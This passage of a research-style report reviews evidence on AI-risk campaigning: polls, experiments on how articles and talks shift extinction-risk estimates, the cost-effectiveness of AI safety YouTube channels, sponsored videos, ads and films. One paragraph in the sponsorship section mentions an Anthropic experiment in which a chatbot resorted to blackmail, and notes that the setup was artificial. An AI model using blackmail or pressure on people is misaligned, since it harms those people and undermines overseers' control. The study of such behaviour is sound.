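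Public opinion may also have changed since the tests. Trippenbach and colleagues ran theirs nine months before the Hugging Face disclosure, and both their test and Engagious' came before September 2026. That month, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people outside the AI companies increasingly took warnings of extinction as a safety alarm. Axios adds that Americans had soured on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before that. If extinction ranked last mainly because people didn't believe it, it could have risen in the ranking since October 2025. Repeating the survey would be a cheap way to find out.

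Earlier trends are hard to establish because the figures conflict. The forum post says the Seismic Foundation found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, who cite the same research among other polls, write that such concern was steady at around 60%. Differences in the questions probably explain the gap, and neither number is a reliable basis for a campaign strategy.

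Campaigners can talk about both existential risk and nearer harms. Experiments with 10,800 people, cited in the forum post, found that reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about nearer harms. Engagious' recommended script includes both. Deciding how much time and money to spend on each is harder, and depends on the campaign's goals.

In July, Engagious' participants supported all six rules whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Several of the rules, such as testing, incident reports and a kill switch, would help against those risks. A campaign for these rules can therefore open with jobs and children and lose little, provided it names the rules it wants. But none of the six would stop a company from building superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence would mean giving up whatever benefits people expect from it, and concern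 about chatbots or layoffs seems unlikely to justify that to most voters. Groups such as ControlAI that want a ban will have to convince people of the extinction risk at some point, even if they don't mention it first.

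## What one article, video or talk does to beliefs about AI risk

Campaigners often have only one article, video or talk to convince people that extinction is a real possibility. Four studies have tested how much a single exposure changes beliefs about the risk. In the three that measured probability estimates, the average rose by 1 to 7 percentage points. In the two that compared each person's answers before and after, more than 60% of people did not change their answer.

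### News items and a Harvard talk

In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on threats to human survival, surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults recruited through the website Prolific. It ran ten surveys of 50 people, each built around one article or video about AI and extinction. These included short articles from Vox and the Washington Post, television clips about Stephen Hawking's warnings, and a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie.

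Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, before and after reading or watching a news item about AI. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Both times, they also listed three events that could cause extinction. About 40% added AI to their second list or moved it higher. Only about 7% had named AI at the start, so roughly half of the participants still left it out minutes after reading or watching the item.

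Videos raised the estimates more than articles did. However, the videos featured famous people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, so the difference may come from the speakers rather than the format.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items. The average estimate rose by 4 to 11 points, depending on the item. The group concluded that trusted outlets have more effect, partly because fewer people listed AI after Fox News items than after items from The Economist or CNN. But one of the smallest rises followed an article in *Time*, and so did the largest, which came from an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky that called for shutting down advanced AI development. Only 50 people saw each item, so a difference of a few points between outlets is weak evidence that one has more effect than another.

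*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. Before and after the event, people gave the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies went largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both times.

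The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean, which rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, is a much better measure of the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each, so a few people changing their answers could move the median by 20 points. Most people (54) did not change their estimate, while 29 raised it and six lowered it.

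Familiarity with the subject made a large difference:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers probably changed their estimates more because they had heard fewer of the arguments before. Their starting point doesn't explain the difference, since the groups began with similar estimates. The fall in the experts' estimates comes from two people and could easily be chance.

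Before the event, 93% of the audience already agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority, so agreement had little room to grow. It rose only to 96%, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. Soares and Kestin were also studying their own event, and Soares had a book to promote, though the anonymous poll and detailed results make this less worrying.

### Arguments and counterarguments

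A written argument on its own changed beliefs much less. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, which the organisers call "small and scrappy". Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again.

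In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rise was 1.3 points. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between the number who raised their estimate and the number who lowered it about one time in 15.

In the first poll, each argument appeared with counterarguments underneath. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate, often after describing the argument as fairly compelling, and only seven raised it. The organisers removed the counterarguments in two of the later polls, and estimates in those polls rose overall. The reversal is too large to dismiss, although the first group was small and the organisers did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments.

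The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments, and its estimates rose. One difference is that Soares was there to answer them, while AI Impacts' readers saw them last and without a reply. A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested following each counterargument with a response, which would be easy to test. Until someone tests this, a campaigner who raises an objection should probably also answer it. Leaving objections out is also risky, because a lawmaker who has heard only one side may soon hear the other from an AI company.

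One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, presented as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity but arguing only that AI might contribute a lot to music. People rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates of the risk. Ratings of how convincing a message is can evidently be nearly useless, which is a problem for any campaign that chooses its messages by asking people which they like.

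The argument from expert opinion, which ControlAI's advisers use to open their briefings, was the least effective at raising estimates. Another reader pointed out that it gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction, while the median participant had begun at 11%, so some people may have moved their answers towards the experts' number. The 2023 extinction statement contains no number, so this result is only weak evidence against ControlAI's pitch, but it does suggest leaving out a probability that sounds low to the audience.

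### Fear and hope

Campaigners also disagree about tone, since a frightening message might get attention but leave people feeling helpless. Johanna, then a master's student at the University of Oxford, tested the effect of tone in a survey experiment with 1,200 Americans. Three groups each read a different article explaining that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control, while a control group read nothing. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

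The best tone depended on the aim:

- **Belief in the risk.** The fearful article raised it most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers chose the highest rating for extinction risk, compared with 2% of the control group.
- **Support for regulation.** All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three could be due to chance.
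- **Support for a six-month pause.** The fearful article had the strongest effect.
- **Intention to read or talk about the risks.** The fearful and hopeful articles both raised it slightly.

Readers found the fearful article less credible than the hopeful one, which seems to have limited its effect. Those who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it, and the hopeful article made regulation seem more effective. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the comparison between articles, because Johanna randomly assigned the articles but not readers' reactions to them.

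The study used only one article for each tone, so other differences in the writing could explain some of the results. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The safest conclusion is that an article about catastrophic risk can raise support for regulation whether its tone is fearful or hopeful. A campaigner who wants a pause or a ban has some reason to prefer a fearful tone, while one who wants a regulator can use more of the article to explain how the regulator would work.

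### Why the results differ

Comparing the studies by their means removes some of the apparent disagreement. The Harvard talk raised the median estimate by 20 points, but it moved the mean about as much as the news items did.

| Study | Participants | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | 500 Americans and Dutch people | One news article or video | Mean estimate up 6.8 points |
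| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a public talk | Talk and discussion of about an hour | Mean estimate up 6.4 points |
| AI Impacts | 500 Americans in the main poll | One short argument | Mean estimate up 1.3 points |
| Johanna | 1,200 Americans | One article or none | Highest risk rating up from 2% to 9% with the fearful article |

The remaining differences are harder to explain because the studies differ in several ways at once. An hour-long talk gives people much more exposure to the subject than a paragraph of text. The Harvard audience had also chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book with an alarming title, and its starting estimate of 50% was ten times the median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. People who choose to attend are probably easier to persuade, but almost half of this audience already knew the subject well, so they had less to learn from the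 talk.

Only Johanna's experiment had a control group that read nothing, so in the others people may have changed their answers simply from being asked twice. AI Impacts found that participants who answered with a slider changed their answers more, in both directions, than those who typed a number, probably because it is hard to put a slider back in the same place.

Participants' wish to please the questioner probably inflated all four results, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that their audience may have felt pressure to give higher estimates. The problem is worst when people report their own change of mind, as in Wilson's pilot study, where 79% said they were more concerned. Wilson took no measurement beforehand and recruited 20 of the 100 participants from friends and family. In the two studies that compared each person's answers before and after, only 20% and 33% raised their probability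 estimate. Concern and probability are different measures, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Experiments with comparison groups tend to find smaller effects. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 test by the website Clearer Thinking in which 403 Americans rated 16 concerns about AI. Half saw only a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the other half also saw a longer description with examples. The longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could be due to chance. The test suggests that extra detail adds little, but it doesn't show that information has no effect, since both groups received some.

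Telling people that the threat is close may not help either. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, Anil Menon and a colleague told randomly chosen groups in March 2024 that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given the earlier dates were not significantly more alarmed than those given 2060. The study was about jobs, and people may react differently to a date for extinction.

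Specialists' beliefs are even harder to change. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) randomly assigned AI researchers and engineers to read either a warning about advanced technology or an ordinary article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and a vivid scenario had about the same effect as the ordinary article. Only 87 people finished the survey, or about 22 per reading, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The result still fits the pattern at Harvard, where those who knew the subject best changed their views least.

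The public is also becoming more familiar with the idea of extinction by AI, so an article that surprised readers in 2022 would surprise fewer of them now. In April 2023, about 12% of Americans named AI without prompting as a possible cause of extinction. A later survey, Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, found that 24% did.

### How long the change lasts

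All four studies measured beliefs within minutes or hours of the message, and none followed up with participants later. The best evidence on whether changes in belief last is mixed and comes from experiments on other topics.

In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned people to read one of five newspaper op-eds and surveyed them again later. Readers moved towards the author's position by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect lasted at least a month. It appeared both in a sample of the public and in an elite sample, which *You might not think so, but reading op-eds can change your mind* (Cummings, 2018) describes as policy experts. The op-eds had almost no effect on opinions about other issues, so readers seem to have responded to the arguments rather than to the experience of taking part.

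In a much longer follow-up, most of the persuasive effect had faded. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people discuss a British policy issue in writing with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included champion debaters and professional canvassers. Among the 2,782 people who answered again five to ten months later, the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (indistinguishable from zero), and the AI systems' effect from 12.9 points to 1.9.

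The two results are compatible if opinions hold for a few weeks and fade over the following months. They may also differ because people read op-eds in one experiment and held a conversation in the other. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect that lasts months is unlikely to be mere politeness. By that argument, the small part of the AI systems' effect that lasted was probably a real change of mind, but it is unclear how much of the rest was.

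Beliefs about extinction could last longer than opinions on a policy, because the idea is memorable and news about AI keeps reminding people of it. They could also fade faster, because nothing in most people's daily lives depends on them. A researcher could find out cheaply by asking the same people the same question one month and six months after the message.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present-day harms

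Some critics argue that extinction warnings, even if they change beliefs, draw attention away from current harms such as biased decisions and deepfakes, and that this suits the technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about attention in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

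In one experiment, participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The headlines about existential risks raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people still considered more likely than catastrophe.

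The one exception was in the second experiment, where people who had seen the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. In the third experiment, the difference was close to zero and slightly in the opposite direction. The third experiment is more reliable than the second because it was larger and everyone in it rated every kind of risk.

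The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make individuals care less about present-day harms. But a person can give two risks a high rating at once, whereas a parliament has limited time, and any it spends on superintelligence is unavailable for deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

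Evidence on institutions is harder to get because many other things affect what they do. Some critics say that talk of extinction fuels hype and investment in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then increased concern about extinction. Even if extinction talk attracted investment, critics would still need to show that the investment made governments neglect present-day harms. Researchers could start by counting parliamentary questions on each kind of harm before and after a campaign such as ControlAI's.

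### What to expect from a busy decision-maker

None of the studies of AI risk tested lawmakers or business executives, so any estimate of how one article or talk would affect them is an inference. Most of the lawmakers ControlAI briefed knew little about AI, like the newcomers at Harvard, whose estimates rose by 12 points. But those newcomers had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. An official who reads an article between meetings is probably more like the online participants, whose estimates rose by 1 to 7 points. An official who already has a firm view probably won't change it.

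Most officials will never read an article that a campaign sends them about AI risk. Suppose a campaign emails one to 1,000 officials and 3% click, as in Purtle and colleagues' trial with state legislators. If all 30 read it and respond like the Existential Risk Observatory's participants, their estimates of the risk will rise by about 7 points on average. If the effect then fades as fast as that of the human persuaders in Hackenburg's experiment, less than half a point will remain by the following year.

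Even if an article raises a lawmaker's estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI from 11% to 18%, the lawmaker may not act any differently. The median American in AI Impacts' polls put the chance at 11% before reading anything. Someone who took that figure seriously would already consider AI one of the most important problems in the world, yet hardly any Americans name it as one.

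A campaign would do better to use an article or talk to ask for something, such as a signature or a promise to meet, because these stay on the record while a belief may fade within months. It should make the request the same day if possible and follow up within about a month, while the effect of a good op-ed would still be measurable.

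## YouTube videos, influencers and films: reach and cost

Few officials will read an article that a stranger emails them, but a good video can reach millions of voters. AI safety groups have spent much more on videos since 2025. Views are easy to count, but it is much harder to work out how valuable they were.

### What a dollar buys

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen compared makers of videos about AI risk by how much viewing they produce for each dollar. Their basic unit is the viewer-minute, which is one minute of a video watched by one person. They then adjust it for quality:

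*Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment*

The last three terms are weights that the person doing the sum has to choose:

- **Audience** is 1 for a person picked at random from the whole world, and higher for people with more influence or more useful skills.
- **Fidelity** measures how well a minute of the video gets its message across, compared with a minute by Robert Miles, who has made AI safety videos for about ten years. If two minutes of a video are worth one of Miles's, its fidelity is 0.5.
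- **Alignment** runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the message is to the one the donor wants people to hear.

Finally, Abramovitch and Chen divide by the cost, which includes the makers' unpaid time, minus any income from advertising and sponsors. Where a creator gave them no data on viewing time, they assumed the average viewer watched a third of the video.

Abramovitch and Chen concluded that good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. They estimated that paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and that promoting an existing YouTube video or running a Super Bowl advertisement would each buy about 8. The channels' advantage is smaller than it looks, because only their figure includes audience weights above 1. Tripling the Super Bowl figure to account for a mostly American audience, as Abramovitch and Chen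 suggest, raises it to 24.

A reader used their spreadsheet to rank ten channels by views per dollar. The last column below shows unweighted viewer-minutes per dollar, roughly reconstructed from that reader's scores.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Viewer-minutes per dollar (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context (by the careers charity 80,000 Hours) | 36 | 350 |
| AI Species (Drew Spartz) | 35 | 340 |
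| Cognitive Revolution (podcast) | 23 | 240 |
| Future of Life Institute | 35 | 170 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 140 |
| The Inside View (Michaël Trazzi on YouTube) | 7 | 60 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 32 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 30 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 20 |
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 18 |

The ranking depends heavily on the unit, since Trazzi's clips come first by views and last by minutes. The weights also change the order. Abramovitch and Chen gave Miles an overall weight of 12, which raises his 32 minutes to about 380. After weighting, AI Species and Cognitive Revolution ranked highest. Rational Animations stayed eighth, mainly because it had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the others combined.

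### How far the answers move

Several creators disputed their figures, and the corrections were large. Trazzi said the estimated viewing time for his TikTok clips was ten times too low. He also counted only four weeks of work, at $2,000 a week. Together, these changes raised his figure from 18 to 389 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch replied that Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks and that unpaid time should count as a cost too. With the corrected viewing time and 13 weeks of work, the figure is 160 minutes per dollar.

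Miles said he had received about $300,000 in grants, not the $1 million Abramovitch had estimated, and that the estimate left out his popular videos for another channel, Computerphile. His numbers give about 480 minutes per dollar, which would put him at the top of the table. That figure is too high because it ignores his unpaid time and Computerphile's costs, but even at $1 million he would have about 144 minutes per dollar. The Future of Life Institute's figure in the table is probably too high as well. Abramovitch counted 17 million views for the institute's whole channel against an estimated cost of $500,000, but Trazzi found that its podcast had only about 1 million views. If the $500,000 paid for the podcast alone, it got two views per dollar, not 35.

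These corrections change the rankings, so the order of the table isn't a reliable guide for donors, although Chen said he was more confident in the relative rankings than in what a quality-adjusted minute is worth. The table is more useful as evidence that several channels cost less than ordinary advertising.

The short film *Writing Doom* (2024), about superintelligence, shows how much depends on guesses. It is 27 minutes long and had 507,000 views when another reader tried the formula on it. If the average viewer watched a third, the film produced 4,563,000 viewer-minutes. Dividing by $20,000 gives 228 per dollar. But $20,000 was the prize the film won in a Future of Life Institute contest, and the reader didn't know whether it covered the cost of making the film. Trazzi has said that his most-viewed podcasts hold people for 12% of their length and a good 12-minute video for about 40%,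 so the share watched could also be well off. These are the viewer-minutes per dollar under different assumptions:

| Cost of the film | 12% watched | One third watched | 40% watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 164 | 456 | 548 |
| $20,000 | 82 | 228 | 274 |
| $60,000 | 27 | 76 | 91 |

Before any weighting, the highest figure is 20 times the lowest. The middle figure of 228 falls to 46 with the overall weight of 0.2 that Abramovitch gave Trazzi's YouTube channel, and rises to more than 2,700 with Miles's weight of 12.

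Success is also hard to repeat. The first big AI in Context video, about the *AI 2027* scenario, cost about $160,000 including staff time and had 8.9 million views by December 2025. It produced roughly 525 viewer-minutes per dollar. The channel's second video cost slightly more and produced about 144 viewer-minutes per dollar, which is still a good result but just over a quarter of the first. The ranking also leaves out people who started a channel and gave up, so it overstates what a new creator is likely to achieve.

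Abramovitch and Chen had a conflict of interest. Chen works for Manifund, a funding platform, and wrote in the newsletter version of the estimate that AI safety videos were among its most popular projects. He added that Manifund might run a fellowship for creators at Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco. Mox then advertised a three-month fellowship for 20 creators on the grounds that each dollar buys about 120 viewer-minutes. Abramovitch and Chen published their method and invited corrections, which makes the conflict less serious, but the estimate was still used to argue for more spending.

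### Watching and acting

Many readers objected that watch time is a poor proxy for impact. The first minute of exposure to an idea probably has more effect than the hundredth, so counting minutes would overrate long videos. Abramovitch replied that hardly anyone acts because of a one-minute clip, and that he would rather have 5 or 6 million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes. Spartz agreed, pointing out that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times more per view for long videos than for short ones. But advertisers want to sell products, and people may buy a product more readily than they write to a politician.

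80,000 Hours guesses that an hour spent watching its videos is worth between 1/300 and 1/3 of an hour spent reading its website. That range is so wide that errors in the viewing figures hardly affect the estimated value of the videos.

The weights can also be criticized for relying partly on a narrow sample. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a high weight partly because he had asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they knew, and everyone thought of Miles first. He met most of them at Mox and at a local social event. That sample is reasonable for recruiting researchers in San Francisco, but a campaign aimed at policymakers would certainly have to enter its own weights, as Abramovitch encourages others to do. He notes that an audience consisting only of the American president might deserve a weight of a billion. On that scale, one senator could be worth more than every other viewer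 of a popular video, but a campaign can't tell from view counts whether any senators watched.

Channels also differ in purpose, and Chen lists three purposes: introducing people to the subject, getting them to act, and informing those who already work on it. Trazzi argued for comparing channels only with others that serve the same purpose, and for counting how many viewers follow a video's call to action.

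Trazzi's best example is a video by a small channel, Siliconversations, made almost entirely to get viewers to email their representatives with ControlAI's online tool. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. A much more polished video that Rational Animations made with ControlAI got about 18 times as many views but, according to Trazzi, led to far fewer emails. Devoting a whole video to one request seems to work better than adding a link to a general explanation, but this compares only two videos, and the channels have different audiences.

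At the rate of ControlAI's UK email campaign, 2,000 emails would have produced only one or two signatures from lawmakers, though that would still be a good result for a cheap video.

### Fellowships and sponsored videos

In 2026, campaigners increasingly paid people who already had an audience. ControlAI got far more views this way than from its own YouTube channel. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the channel's videos got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million and an episode of Hank Green's science programme *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. We don't know what ControlAI paid, so we can't compare these videos with the channels in the table.

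The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects by April 2026, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks. It required 60% of their output in that time to deal with AI's effects on society, which can include automation at work as well as catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about AI and jobs to a TikTok audience that is about 70% women, many of them from the African diaspora. These viewers would probably never come across a channel about AI safety, and messages about jobs did well in the American message test.

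Seeking a larger audience can make a campaign less accurate. Spartz told the fellows that one of his videos, about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail, did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". It then got 10 million views. He did find the murder detail in Anthropic's paper, but the experiment was artificial. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese article on who is producing anxiety about AI, notes that the researchers deliberately left the model no acceptable alternative, and that headlines and short videos tend to omit this condition. A lawmaker who repeats the headline and later learns about the condition may trust the next warning less.

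A campaign also gives up some control over what a creator says elsewhere. Green told the newspaper that he takes a range of views seriously but leans towards thinking the idea that AI would kill everyone is "silly". His doubts may make him more credible to viewers who share them, but they also make him a poor spokesman for ControlAI's position.

### Who paid for the message

Sponsorship is most problematic when viewers can't tell who is behind a message. A writer at fromjason.xyz objects that Green's video ends by recommending ControlAI, which also financed it. Sponsors ordinarily pay for a break in a programme about something else, but this programme was about the sponsor's own cause. Disclosing the payment informs viewers but doesn't make the recommendation independent.

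Secret payments would be worse. In September 2026 the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder said that a lobbying firm had offered her a large fee to warn that AI would destroy humanity. According to Huxiu, the firm would not name its client and had already written the script, including which papers to cite and how frightened to look. She refused. There is no public trace of the money, so the offer can't be tied to any of the groups in this section.

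Opponents of strict AI regulation also pay creators. Huxiu reports that one such group, Build American AI, offered $5,000 for each optimistic post. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) identifies more than 80 influencers on X who probably took money to share articles favourable to the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Model Republic inferred the payments from patterns in the posts, most of which didn't mention a sponsor. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI.

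David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, blames safety campaigners' funding for Americans' dislike of the technology. Fortune (2025) reports that he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China but 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and called the cause "propaganda money". The campaigners do receive much of their money from donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct giving to where it does the most good. But the two countries differ in so many other ways that the poll is almost no evidence of the funding's effect. Common complaints about AI, such as job losses and power bills, also aren't those donors' main concern.

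The charge can do damage even if it is wrong, because a lawmaker who suspects that someone paid to stir up public concern has an excuse to ignore it. Naming the funder at the start of a video has little downside by comparison.

### Advertisements for each party

Television lets a campaign show different messages to Republicans and Democrats. In June 2025 the Alliance for Secure AI, a new group seeking a coalition of left and right, spent six figures on two advertisements in the Washington area. The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025) describes both.

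The version for Fox News and Newsmax showed Senator Ted Cruz asking Elon Musk about the odds of killer robots annihilating humanity. Musk answered, "Likely 20 percent." The former Trump adviser Steve Bannon then warned that technology companies would eliminate workers. The version for MSNBC and CNN left out extinction and instead showed the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein calling AI the most disruptive thing ever to hit labour markets, and Senator Bernie Sanders saying that today's jobs would not exist in 10 or 15 years.

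The Alliance sensibly chose speakers whom each audience was likely to know and trust. But a year later, warnings from Musk and other company heads did not move conservatives in Engagious' dial tests, so the first half of the conservative advertisement may have been the weaker one. Cruz asking the question could have helped. Nobody appears to have tested the two versions against each other or against a single advertisement for everyone.

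The Future of Life Institute's campaign, Protect What's Human, was much bigger. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced in February that the institute planned to spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. According to Huxiu, one advertisement featured a mother talking about her child's suicide. The campaign also recruited builders, teachers, parents and veterans to make videos.

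Television, streaming and online advertisements in North Carolina, aimed at convincing state lawmakers that time was running out, cost about $1.2 million, according to Cardinal & Pine (2026). At the Super Bowl's price per viewer-minute, that would buy roughly 18 million views of a 30-second advertisement, or fewer than two per state resident. The same money would pay for a great many briefings with the state's 170 legislators. An advantage of advertisements over briefings is that legislators know their voters see them too.

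Public First Action used advertising to reward lawmakers who had already backed safeguards on AI. Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* reports that the group began with more than $7 million of advertisements featuring four Republicans: Byron Donalds, Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody. That is about $1.75 million each. The advertisements could make other Republicans less afraid to join these four, especially as industry-funded committees are spending heavily on the other side.

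### The AI Doc and earlier issue films

The most ambitious attempt to reach the public was the feature film *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, directed by Oscar winner Daniel Roher. It premiered at Sundance in January 2026 and opened in American cinemas on 27 March. According to Daily Entertainment World, Roher first listens to people who expect doom, then to optimists, and finally looks for a position between them. The trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April, but that figure doesn't measure the film's audience, since people who watch a trailer may never see the film.

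The film reached Netflix in the United States on 15 September, as Moore (2026) had reported in *Sundance Documentary ‘The AI Doc’ Sets September Netflix Release*. In *What Are the Odds?* (2026), the conservative writer Kyle Becker found it suspicious that a Senate bill for an AI "kill switch" appeared at the same time. The timing is poor evidence of a plot or of the film's influence on the bill, since senators could already have seen the film in March.

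Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who campaigns on the harms of technology, has linked *The AI Doc* to *The Day After*, according to Netflix Junkie's *The Next ‘Social Dilemma’?*. Trippenbach and colleagues also treat *The Day After* as a precedent, along with *An Inconvenient Truth*. Both of these earlier films had huge audiences, but their measured effects were modest.

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a drama about nuclear war, when ABC broadcast it in November 1983. Studies that questioned people before and after found little change in their views on nuclear policy. President Reagan had seen the film a few weeks earlier and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He didn't change his immediate plans, and new American missiles began arriving in West Germany within days of the broadcast. Admirers of the film connect his reaction with the treaty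 he signed in 1987 to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles, though by then the Soviet Union also had a new leader who wanted a deal.

There is better evidence that *An Inconvenient Truth* affected behaviour. The economist Grant Jacobsen compared purchases of carbon offsets, which people buy to compensate for their own emissions, in areas near cinemas that showed the film and areas further away. Purchases near the cinemas rose by about 50% in the two months after its release, but there was little sign that the same people bought offsets again a year later. The psychologist Jessica Nolan found that the film made viewers more willing to cut their emissions, but that they did not necessarily do so.

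Buying an offset takes a few minutes and needs no one else's agreement. Viewers of *The AI Doc* can't make AI safer by buying something, so its makers would need to give them a political task, and do so quickly if the effect fades as it did for offsets.

### Officials who watched or read something

Averages over millions of viewers could hide a film's effect on one influential viewer. The best-documented case is *WarGames*, a thriller in which a teenager breaks into a military computer. President Reagan watched it in June 1983 and asked General John Vessey, the head of the armed forces, whether this could really happen. Vessey investigated and reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Fifteen months later, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. The film prompted his question, but the directive also depended on officials who already understood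 the problem and could draft a response.

The evidence that such works changed policy is weaker for AI. In 2023, President Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain, a few months before he signed an executive order on AI safety. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said the film gave Biden more to worry about. But the White House had already been working on AI for months, so the order would very probably have come anyway. Vice President JD Vance discussed *AI 2027* in a May 2025 interview and said he had read it, but the administration continued to oppose strict regulation.

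Senator Sanders has gone furthest in public. He appeared in a viral video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, and in spring 2026 he hosted a panel on AI's existential threat with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, criticise the panel as part of his "descent into doomerism". Campaigners could reasonably count the panel as a case of a lawmaker raising the issue. But Sanders helped deliver the video's message rather than being persuaded by it, and he had been warning about AI and jobs since at least 2025. Conversations with people like Ladish and Tegmark are more likely to explain his newer concern about existential risk than anything he watched on YouTube.

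## Reaching business owners and executives

Lawmakers hear from employers as well as voters. AI companies already lobby ministers and spend heavily on elections. If other businesses asked for limits on AI, politicians would find it harder to dismiss safety rules as bad for the economy.

Campaigners can approach three business audiences with different powers. The head of a large firm can decide which AI systems the firm buys, require suppliers to show their safety test results, and probably get a meeting with a minister. The owner of a small firm spends too little for an AI company to notice, but every lawmaker represents many such owners, and lobbyists like to speak on their behalf. Investors and insurers can attach conditions to the funding and insurance they provide, which affects many firms at once. Only a few companies could build superintelligence, so most businesses can influence extinction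 risk only as customers, shareholders or lobbyists.

### What business leaders worry about

Business leaders have become much more worried about AI, but mainly about what it could do to their own firms. Allianz (2026) asked 3,338 risk management experts in 97 countries about the main risks to business, and AI came second, up from tenth a year earlier. The category covers problems such as faulty implementation, legal liability and misinformation. Allianz also reports that 44% saw more benefits than risks from AI for their industry, while 19% saw more risks than benefits.

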